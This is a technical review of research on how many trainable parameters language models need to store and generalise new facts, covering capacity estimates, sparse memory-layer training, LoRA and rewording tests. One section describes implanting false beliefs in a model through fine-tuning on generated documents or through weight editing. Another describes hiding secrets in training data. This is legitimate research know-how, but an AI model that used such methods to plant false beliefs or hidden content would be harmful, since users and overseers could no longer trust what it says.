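Encoding a token with that probability still takes 5.5 of its 11 bits, so the adapter could save at most half. When the researchers added one trainable number that multiplies all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on the pretrained model with the same addition.

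Adding one parameter, which can hold at most 32 bits, raised total storage from about 140,000 bits to 635,000. A single parameter can therefore increase storage by far more than its own capacity, because it affects how much the other parameters can store. The three trainable scaling factors in the Michigan group's memory layers may have worked in the same way, since they also coincided with a large gain.

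### Two bits or 3.6

Researchers usually cite one of two figures for whole models trained from scratch. Morris and colleagues measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in models that store each parameter in 16 bits, and 3.83 in models that use 32. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the bits used to store a parameter hold no information about the training data. The averages cover models with 1 to 8 layers, and individual values ranged from 2.9 to 4.2.

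In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated that a model stores 2 bits per parameter. They used artificial facts, each consisting of a name, an attribute and a value, and found that the figure held even when they rounded the parameters to 8 bits. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Their figure is more relevant here than Morris and colleagues' because it counts knowledge that the model can use in other tasks, whereas Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which the model only has to continue.

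Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter after showing the model each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In a different set-up, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted a line through the capacities of small transformers trained on random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of commercial models from the facts they know, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

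The result also depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, and looked for the smallest model that could learn all of them. Each subject was a single token with its own trainable embedding vector. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the smallest model had vectors of 19 entries and only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, less than a tenth of a parameter per fact. Each object carries $\log_2 16{,}640 \approx 14$ bits, so counting only the parameters outside the table would give about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or even a 32-bit number can hold.

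The missing storage is in the embedding table, which contains 99% of the parameters. Counting the table, the model has about 321,000 parameters, or 6.4 per fact, and stores 2.18 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's value. Storage stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter across the six largest sets of facts.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe how such a model works. A subject's embedding contains a mixture of the vectors for all its attributes, and a small feed-forward layer picks out the one that matches the relation. When they gave the subjects new, suitable embeddings and kept the feed-forward layer frozen, the model answered an entirely new set of facts correctly. The number of parameters in that layer would therefore be a poor measure of how much the model knows.

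### Ten parameters against 25,600

If the cat's name is one of a million equally likely answers, picking it out takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits. Storing those bits takes 10 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, and 5 or 6 at 3.6 bits. The 25 slots that were enough for the *Rising Damp* fact contain 25,600 trainable parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold 51,200 bits, or more than 2,500 such names.

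Even 20 bits may be too many. The number of bits a model has to learn is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave the answer before training. If it gave "Vienna" a probability of one in a thousand, it had to learn about 10 bits. For a likely guess such as "4 years", it may have had to learn only 3 or 4.

The slot count is therefore far above the information minimum. Even a single slot would exceed it, because its 1,024 trainable numbers could store about 100 names at 2 bits per number. The 415 bits that specify which 25 slots changed are alone twenty times as many as the name needs. Gradient descent also spreads the change over all the slots it is allowed to alter, because the loss doesn't depend on how many numbers carry the answer.

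An older experiment suggests that extra trainable parameters often speed up memorisation even when they aren't needed for storage. *Memorization for Good* (2023), a study of language models as a tool for encryption, trained GPT-2 only along a fixed number of random directions in the space of its weights, with one trainable parameter per direction. With 1,000 parameters, the model learned random orderings of bytes perfectly. It took 1,673 passes to learn messages of 3,000 tokens with 10,000 parameters, and 184 passes with 100,000. For messages of 1,000 tokens, the same increase in parameters shortened training from 58 passes to 45.

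A capacity of 2 bits per parameter is an average over thousands of items that fill a model or adapter to its limit. It might not apply to a single fact, for several reasons, so it would also be wrong to conclude that 10 well-chosen parameters could replace the 25 slots.

The main reason is that the model has to find the fact from the question. A random sequence is easy to find because the test begins with exactly the tokens that the model saw in training. The question about the cat has its own wording, and it must lead to "Vienna" while thousands of questions about other cats and other sitcoms must not. Ten numbers might encode the name, but they would also have to encode a rule for when to use it. In the Meta model, the frozen keys provide this rule and don't count as trainable parameters. In Basareh and colleagues' models, each subject has its own token, which makes the fact even easier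 to find. This is probably why 6.4 parameters per fact can be enough in those models.

Bits per parameter also fell as the adapters got smaller, from 3.40 at rank 16 to 2.39 at rank 1. The smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues measured had 12,288 parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the 10 in the calculation. Nobody knows how the trend continues below 12,288 parameters.

And a single fact may run out of repetitions long before it runs out of room. Tan and colleagues tested this in a second set of experiments, in which they hid secrets in the training data for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Most of the examples asked for one field of an invented personnel record that was printed in the prompt. In a few, the answer appeared only as the training target, as in "What is the code of user80400?", so the adapter had to store it. One version used 36 identifiers of eight digits, each worth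 26.4 bits and thus a little more than the cat's name. They trained a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million parameters for three passes over the data:

| Appearances in the training set | Times seen in three passes | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 |

The 36 identifiers total 950 bits, while an adapter of this size should be able to hold several million. Although it had more than enough room, the adapter stored only a sixth of an identifier it had seen three times. Tan and colleagues asked for each secret in the same words as in training, so the table shows how much training it takes to store an answer under one wording, which is an easier task than the one in the Meta experiment.

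One could measure the real capacity of the 25 slots in the Meta experiment by training more and more facts into them until answers fail. The limit would probably be far below 2,500 facts. Two questions that read the same slots with nearly the same weights get nearly the same lookup result, and the layers above can't turn one vector into two different names. How many facts fit would depend on how differently the questions read the slots, which the frozen keys determine.

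### Linear growth and square roots

Mathematicians have worked out how many facts a network could hold if someone chose its parameters well. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. Give each subject $x$ a random vector $e_x$ and each answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$, all of length 1 and with $d$ entries. If $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$, one can store $N$ facts by adding up one product per fact:

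$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector of a subject gives

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

The output contains the right answer at full strength, plus some interference from every other fact. The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Another fact adds to a wrong answer's score by the product of two such dot products, one between the subjects and one between the answers, so its contribution is typically about $1/d$. These contributions have random signs, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right answer scores about 1, which is the highest score as long as $\sqrt{N}/d$ is well below 1. $N$ can therefore grow almost as fast as $d^2$, the number of entries in the matrix.

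The number of facts the matrix can store is therefore proportional to its number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the vectors are random and that no two subjects share an answer. Nichani and colleagues prove similar results for a feed-forward layer and for a one-layer transformer that has to find the subject and the relation among irrelevant tokens. In the transformer, the attention layer must be large enough to recognise every subject and relation before the model can look up any fact, so finding the fact again takes parameters. When they trained small models of this kind, the number of facts learned grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as predicted.

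They also prove that storing $N$ random facts, each with $M$ possible answers, takes at least $N \log_2 M$ bits with any method. For one fact with a million possible answers, this lower limit is the 20 bits from above. The limit doesn't count the vectors for subjects and answers, which the proof treats as given, much as the slot counts leave out the frozen keys.

Other theorems seem to allow far more storage per parameter. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds on a construction by Vardi and colleagues that memorises $N$ examples with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, so a million examples would need on the order of a thousand parameters. Basareh and colleagues cite a similar theorem for transformers by Kajitsuka and Sato.

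The constructions depend on conditions that trained models don't meet. In Yu and colleagues' version, each label is a yes or a no, and inputs with different labels must be a minimum distance apart. The network is only 6 neurons wide but has about $\sqrt{N}$ layers. Most importantly, each parameter needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits of precision, as Nichani and colleagues point out. A million yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters must hold about a thousand bits each. A thousand 16-bit numbers can hold only 16,000 bits in total. The constructions therefore reduce the number of parameters, but the total number of bits still grows linearly with the number of labels.

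Yu and colleagues also prove that, for almost every kind of data they consider, there is a network with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters that labels every training example correctly but fails to generalise to new ones.

Another of their theorems is more relevant to fine-tuning. If the examples come from a source in which the two labels are always clearly separated, a fixed number of parameters is enough for any number of examples. The labels then follow a rule, and once the network encodes that rule, it doesn't need to store anything more for further examples. Random facts follow no such rule, so each new one adds its own bits.

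### Thirteen parameters for a skill

Practical experiments have found a similar difference between facts and skills. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, February 2026) reported that training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

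Their method, TinyLoRA, shrinks LoRA by fixing nearly all of it in advance. To each weight matrix $W$ it adds a product of four matrices, $U \Sigma R V^{\top}$, in which

$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ itself and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training sets only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which all the weight matrices in the model can share. Every edit therefore affects the whole network, and the small number of trained values describes how freely training can steer the change. Similarly, ROME trains 4,096 numbers to alter 67 million weights.

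So few numbers are probably enough because the model could already solve most of the problems. If it finds the right answer three times out of four, making that answer certain takes only $-\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.4$ bits of information, compared with 20 bits for the name of an unknown cat. The same adjustment can also help with thousands of problems, for example by making the model work through more steps before it answers. A thousand new facts share no such adjustment, so at 20 bits each they would need 20,000 bits.

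Several of the paper's results suggest that the models already had the skill before this training. Training a single parameter improved the score by 4 points. Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best score. Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every size of update, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The gain also depends on the test setup. In another of the paper's evaluations, which takes its baselines from earlier work, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Part of the jump from 76% may have come from learning how to present an answer.

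The 13-parameter result depends on reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes those more probable. Supervised training, used in all the fact experiments so far, teaches the model to predict a given text. On worked solutions, it did much worse than GRPO, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model must absorb under each method. With supervised training, the model has to learn to predict all of the hundreds of tokens in a worked solution, including accidents of wording, whereas a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit.

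This economy has a drawback. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on planted secrets with GRPO and with supervised training, this time also using two-digit codes, which hold 6.6 bits each. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in these codes, while GRPO stored none. Over the whole GRPO run, the model made 1,536 guesses at a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, and between 0 and 10 of them were right. It never guessed an eight-digit identifier correctly. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces sometimes, so it would have little chance of teaching the cat's name to a model that would say "Vienna" once in a million attempts.

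Supervised training and GRPO both raised the model's accuracy on three-digit addition from 77% to about 95%. Tan and colleagues estimated that the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training sums under supervised training and 57 under GRPO, not counting what helps with any sum. Both amounts are less than a tenth of a bit per example. The model hardly had to memorize the examples to get better at addition, whereas it could learn the secrets only by memorizing them.

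In a follow-up, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether an adapter as small as TinyLoRA can be trained without gradients. Their program tries a setting of the adapter's trainable numbers, counts how many problems the model solves with it, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. With up to four trainable numbers, this method matched or beat GRPO on average, using about 30% of the computation.

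With two trainable parameters, the search beat GRPO on GSM8K by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by at most 0.2 points for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size. Perhaps two parameters can't improve those other models much, whatever their values. If so, results like the 13-parameter one depend on what a particular model learned in pretraining and don't show how many parameters a skill requires in general.

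This kind of search works because a slightly better setting solves slightly more problems, so the program can measure its progress. For a name the model never produces, nearly every setting would score zero. Supervised training avoids this problem because it can raise the probability of "Vienna" from one in a million to two in a million and continue from there. By the bit count, 13 numbers are enough to store the name, but neither group tested whether supervised training could fit it into them without making the model say "Vienna" everywhere.

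## Behavioural tests: whether a learned fact survives rewording

A few numbers may be enough to store the name "Vienna", but the model also has to produce it when a question uses wording it hasn't seen. Lin and colleagues test this to some extent. They train on statements and then ask a question, so a right answer requires some transfer from one wording to another. But they ask only one question per fact, the TriviaQA question from which they wrote the statements. They don't report accuracy on several unseen wordings, or how it changes with the number of trainable slots $t$. Twenty-five slots were enough for one question about the cat, but it is unknown whether they are enough for other wordings.

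### Two accounts of a small sufficient set

There are two ways to explain why so few slots were enough. On the content account, the model reads the trained slots whenever the cat in *Rising Damp* is at issue, however someone phrases the question. On the wording account, it reads them because the question and the training statements share certain words. The published result fits both, since "Rising Damp" appears in the question and in all three printed statements. Other questions could separate them:

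| Question | Content account | Wording account |
|---|---|---|
| In *Rising Damp*, what was the cat called? | Right | Right |
| What did the landlord Rigsby call his cat in the 1970s sitcom? | Right | Probably wrong, because the title is missing |
| Which sitcom had a cat called Vienna? | Right, if the slots hold the fact as a whole | Right only if some training statements put the name before the title |

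The question about Rigsby is a better test of the content account than the reversed question. Training at the word "Damp" changes value vectors so that "Vienna" becomes more likely later in the text, but it does nothing to make "Rising Damp" more likely after "Vienna", so a wrong answer to the reversed question would be weak evidence against the account. A right answer wouldn't be strong evidence for it either, because two of the three printed statements about the cat put the name first.

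Another possibility is that the content account holds only for well-known subjects. Eleven layers process the question before the memory layer reads any slots, and if the model knows the show well, they may turn "the landlord Rigsby" into something close to the internal state for *Rising Damp*. They would not be able to do this for an obscure subject, because the model has little except the name.

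There is a complication in testing this at the smallest sufficient $t$. Take one head, a training token $x$, the original question $q$ and a reworded question $q'$, and compare how much each question overlaps with the training token in the trained slots $T$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} s_i(x)\, s_i(q')}{\sum_{i \in T} s_i(x)\, s_i(q)}$$

A gradient step moves the lookup result for $q'$ by $\rho$ times as much as the result for $q$. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and training has moved the result for $q$ just far enough for a right answer. The model then still gets the reworded question wrong, although 25% more training would fix it. If $\rho$ is zero, no amount of training helps. So a failure at the smallest sufficient $t$ doesn't show that the slots depend on wording. A researcher would have to train somewhat further and see whether the model then answers the reworded question correctly.

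A model that says "Vienna" in reply to everything would pass all these tests, so the tests need questions with other answers, such as the name of the cat in *Sabrina the Teenage Witch*. They also need facts that the model didn't already know. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) checked for this before fine-tuning. Six models from the Qwen and Llama families correctly answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of a sample of questions about the facts to be taught, and in runs on single facts the researchers discarded every fact that the model already got right. The thousand trivia facts in the slot experiment meet this requirement less well, since the model could probably answer some of them already.

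Pan and colleagues tested something close to the Rigsby question in ordinary transformers. Their edits to about twenty neurons usually carried over to another name for the subject, but edits to randomly chosen neurons did so less often. So a small change can survive renaming, and how often it does depends partly on which parameters change.

### What varied wording does to storage

The training text has a much larger effect, which Allen-Zhu and Li measured in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They trained models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the same types of question about the other half.

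With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly. When they had the biography up to a given attribute, they predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. But they could answer few of the questions unless the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
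| One wording in five different sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model, fitted a simple classifier to its internal state at various points in a biography, and tested how early in the text the classifier could predict the person's employer. With a single biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, until the word just before the employer. With five shuffled biographies per person, it was right nearly 100% of the time as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

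When the order is fixed, the employer always follows the birth date, the university and the other details, so the model can learn to predict the employer from them. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains none of those details. When the order varies, only the name always comes before the other attributes, so the model learns to link each attribute to the name. The exception in the first row of the table fits this explanation well. Accuracy on birth dates was 33%, far above the average, and the birth date was the only attribute that always came directly after the name.

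Something similar should apply to memory slots, because the training statements determine which words the new information is attached to. If every statement about the cat had first mentioned the actor who played Rigsby, some of that information might have ended up in slots that the model reads at the actor's name, and the model would not read those slots when answering the question. Training more slots might not help, because the extra slots could be attached to the same wrong words.

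Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the number of trainable parameters, but only in the question-and-answer stage. They tried LoRA with ranks from 2 to 32 on two of the attention matrices, combined with ranks of up to 128 on the word embeddings, as well as full fine-tuning. They also used a larger model and up to 1,350 passes over the biographies. None of this made up for having a single biography per person. Full fine-tuning gave nearly perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning set but still failed on other people.

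This is good evidence that making more parameters trainable later can't fix badly stored facts. It doesn't show how many parameters are needed to store a fact well, because every parameter was trainable while the models learned the biographies.

Several findings suggest that a model doesn't always need varied wording for every fact. Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of their invented people several biographies and others only one, and accuracy also improved for the people with one. Linking facts to names seems to be partly a general skill that a model can learn from some people's biographies and apply to other people. When they mixed the questions and answers into the first stage of training rather than adding them later, accuracy reached 86.6% on held-out people with one biography each.

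*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) first trains a language model to memorise pairs of subjects and answers, joined only by a meaningless token. It then trains the model on ordinary questions about a small part of these pairs, after which the model can answer such questions about the rest. Training on a single well-chosen question format can be enough to produce this result.

This result is probably consistent with the biography result, although it appears to contradict it. In the memorised pairs, nothing between the subject and the answer could serve as a clue, so the model has to link the answer to the subject from the start. The birth date had the same advantage in the biographies because of its position. Ordinary pretraining may also have already taught a model to link facts to names. For the cat, the model may therefore need fewer than 64 paraphrases, provided that the few it gets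 connect the name to the show.

### From paraphrases to varied documents

Paraphrasing adds only rather limited variety to training text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025; Jessy Lin is also first author of the slot experiment) compared it with other ways of preparing text. In Active Reading, a model looks at a document and proposes ways of studying it, such as building a timeline, linking it to related facts or making up an analogy. It then applies each of these to the document, and the results become training text.

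They tested this on 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each method they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps, and the methods that generate text each produced about 4 billion words:

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles themselves, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
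| Active Reading, with a description of the test | 66.3% |

For comparison, the untrained model answered 65.9% when it had the relevant articles in front of it.

Generating more paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to rephrase an article. The researchers also checked whether some methods had left out more of the answers than others, by counting how many of 100 questions could be answered from each method's texts. The differences were small, and the generated questions and answers covered the most, although they led to lower scores than Active Reading. The more successful methods tended to produce texts with fewer phrases in common. This variety may explain their higher scores, but four methods are too few to demonstrate it.

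Some of the differences may come from how closely the training text resembles the test. A program that writes thousands of questions about an article will sometimes write the test question or a close variant. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) keeps its rephrasing prompts separate so that generated questions can't leak into the comparison. In a second test by Lin, Berges and colleagues, which involved extracting information from company reports, generated questions did about as well as paraphrases (44.2% against 43.9%), while Active Reading reached 66.2%. Active Reading's advantage over paraphrases therefore holds up better across the two tests than that of generated questions.

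All these figures are for thousands of articles learned together. When a model learns one subject at a time, training on paraphrases can let it answer direct questions very well but still leave the fact poorly connected to everything else it has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found this in models taught false claims.

One of their invented facts is that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A program wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if this were true, and the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on them and an equal amount of ordinary web text. Besides asking the model about cakes directly, they had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To use the fact in the last two tasks, the model had to work out its consequences.

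To test the effect of variety, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how different the documents were. At one extreme, all of them were paraphrases of a single description. Variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but on the indirect tasks, varied documents led to much better results than paraphrases. A reworded question is therefore a fairly easy test. Even if the model in the slot experiment had been given several rewordings and had answered them all correctly, we couldn't assume that it would use the cat's name in a task that doesn't ask for it.

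### Edits compared with training on documents

Slocum and colleagues used the same tests to compare three ways of giving a model a false belief: training it on documents, instructing it in the prompt, and editing it with AlphaEdit, a method in the same family as ROME. They implanted 24 facts of varying plausibility, one at a time, mostly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Editing did badly on nearly all the tests. It often taught the model one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the belief tended to collapse when the researchers told the model to examine it critically or had another model argue against it. Training on documents did well on the indirect tasks and produced beliefs that withstood these challenges, except with facts that plainly contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

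The methods differ in how they compute the change and in the text they use, so this result doesn't establish that small, targeted changes produce shallow knowledge. AlphaEdit updates whole weight matrices, so its changes may not even be smaller. The facts also suited AlphaEdit poorly. Each came with several paragraphs of supporting detail, which the researchers had to break up into single statements linking a subject to an object. Some of these were awkward, such as one about a voting margin in a Kansas referendum.

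Editing each statement in many different wordings didn't consistently improve the results. The researchers' explanation is that AlphaEdit, like ROME, takes its address from the last token of the subject's name, where the model's internal state also reflects all the words before it. A long introduction to the sentence therefore becomes part of the address, and a question without the introduction may not match it. The edits worked best with short subjects close to their objects. This dependence on the surrounding words makes it difficult to attach a complicated fact to a single point in the text, whatever the number of parameters.

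The cat's name should be much easier to teach than the cake temperature. The model was trained on thousands of recipes that give 350°F, and probably on little or nothing that contradicts the name "Vienna". Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to the false answer beforehand was a good predictor of how well the belief took hold. So their failures with implausible facts are weak evidence about trivia the model has never come across.

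### Questions in the reverse direction

Fine-tuned models often can't recall a fact when the prompt reverses the order used in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Some celebrities always appeared with the name first, others with the description first. When the prompt gave the part that had come second in training, the model was no more likely to produce the matching first part than a random alternative, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

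The training objective accounts for much of this, because neither a sentence that begins with the director's name nor a paraphrase that keeps the same order contains an example of the name following the film.

Changing the training objective can largely remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama, which predicts the next word, scored 0% on a reversal task, while GLM, which is trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues changed the data instead in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names and other chosen phrases left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of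 compute.

Golovneva and colleagues point out that the problem also appears in models trained on trillions of tokens with all their parameters trainable. A limit on the number of trainable parameters can't be the cause in those models. If a model with 25 trained slots failed on "Which sitcom had a cat called Vienna?", it would make sense to first check how many of its training statements put the cat's name before the sitcom's title.

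### The same text with fewer trainable parameters

Most of this research varies the text and keeps the trainable parameters the same. To learn what the size of the trainable set does, we need experiments that do the opposite, and there are only a few. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) is probably the closest. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen model at low precision. The paper also includes runs with standard LoRA on Qwen3-1.7B, which measured exact match on reworded questions about the new facts, along with average performance on unrelated tests:

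| LoRA rank | Reworded questions | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 79% | 52.0% |
| 32 | 86% | 40.2% |

Quadrupling the number of trainable parameters raised the score on reworded questions by ten points and lowered scores elsewhere by almost 17. Smaller trainable sets may generalise less well to paraphrases, or the model may have learned fewer of the facts with them, which would lower its score under any wording. The paper describes higher ranks as storing the new associations more reliably, which could mean only that the model learned more of the facts.

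The number of trainable parameters can't be the whole explanation. In the main QLoRA experiments, full fine-tuning trained by far the most parameters, but its results were similar to those of rank 8, and its model stayed comparatively close to the original. The explanation may be how far training moves the model, which also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

A result from Slocum and colleagues supports this interpretation. They usually trained adapters of rank 64. With rank 1, the false beliefs were much weaker after a single pass over the documents, but they were strong again after ten passes. Much of the small adapter's disadvantage was therefore slower learning, which more training could make up for. But a rank-1 adapter for a model of that size still has millions of trainable numbers, so we can't tell from this result what happens with 25,600.

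In the slot experiment, LoRA and full fine-tuning could match sparse training on Wikipedia pages that Lin and colleagues had rewritten with Active Reading. The sparse runs had about 10 million trainable numbers at each step, less than 1% as many as full fine-tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning also did much better here than with single trivia facts, which the researchers attribute to the more varied text. With good training text, then, the number of trainable parameters seems to matter less. This evidence is limited, because there were only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points would be hard to detect, and because the budget of 10,000 slots is 400 times the cat's 25.

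With only 25 trained slots, the model might read none of them when a question is reworded. Suppose it has a 10% chance of reading any given trained slot, independently of the others. The chance that it reads none of the 25 is then $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, and if it reads none, training can't have affected the first word of the answer. With 100 slots the chance is practically zero. But real slots aren't independent. If they all respond to the title of the show, the model could miss all 100 as easily as all 25 when the question leaves out the title. More slots protect against rewording only if they respond to different parts of the fact, and nobody has published measurements that show whether they do.

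Training a small set of slots could also help a fact survive rewording. TF-IDF mostly selects slots that many paraphrases share, and leaving out the rest should stop the model from storing details of individual sentences. But training every slot the batch reads gave about the same trivia scores, so those details don't seem to hurt the model's answers, at least with one question per fact.

The QLoRA results don't strongly support another plausible argument for small sets, that they do less damage to the rest of the model, including the general command of language it needs to understand a new wording. At rank 64, the model did badly on unrelated tests but still answered questions about the new facts accurately. Forgetting may have to be severe before it affects simple rewordings.

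One argument for small sets concerns which parameters stay frozen. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studies models that start to ignore the subject of a question. When asked for someone's occupation, such a model may answer "actor" because that is a common occupation. The paper fine-tunes Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on questions about either well-known or little-known facts and tests them on other questions. Training on the better-known half of the facts gave scores 4 to 7 points higher on all three test sets.

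They explain this with a one-layer transformer. It stores facts in a value matrix $W_V$, and the strength with which it links a subject $s$ to an answer $a$ is

$$S = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ gives the fixed vector for a token. The model can answer wrongly even though the fact is still in $W_V$, if its attention to the subject falls to $d/S$ or below, where $d$ is a constant. A weakly stored fact has a small $S$ and needs more attention. Training on weakly stored facts shifts attention away from the subject and towards the type of question, which makes the problem worse for other weakly stored facts.

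Lin, Berges and colleagues saw what looks like a similar error. When asked who received a certain award in 2010, one of their models named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. The model had evidently learned which names go with the award, but not which year goes with each name.

The slot experiment freezes the attention matrices, so training can't shift attention by changing them. This might make sparse training less prone to such errors than LoRA on the attention matrices, but the advantage is only theoretical so far. Ghosal and colleagues did not test memory layers, and the facts they used had all appeared in the model's earlier training. The trained slots also feed into ten more layers, and can change what those layers attend to without changing their weights. And if the model reads some of the 25 slots at the word "cat" in any question about a sitcom, it could start to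 answer "Vienna" for other cats too.
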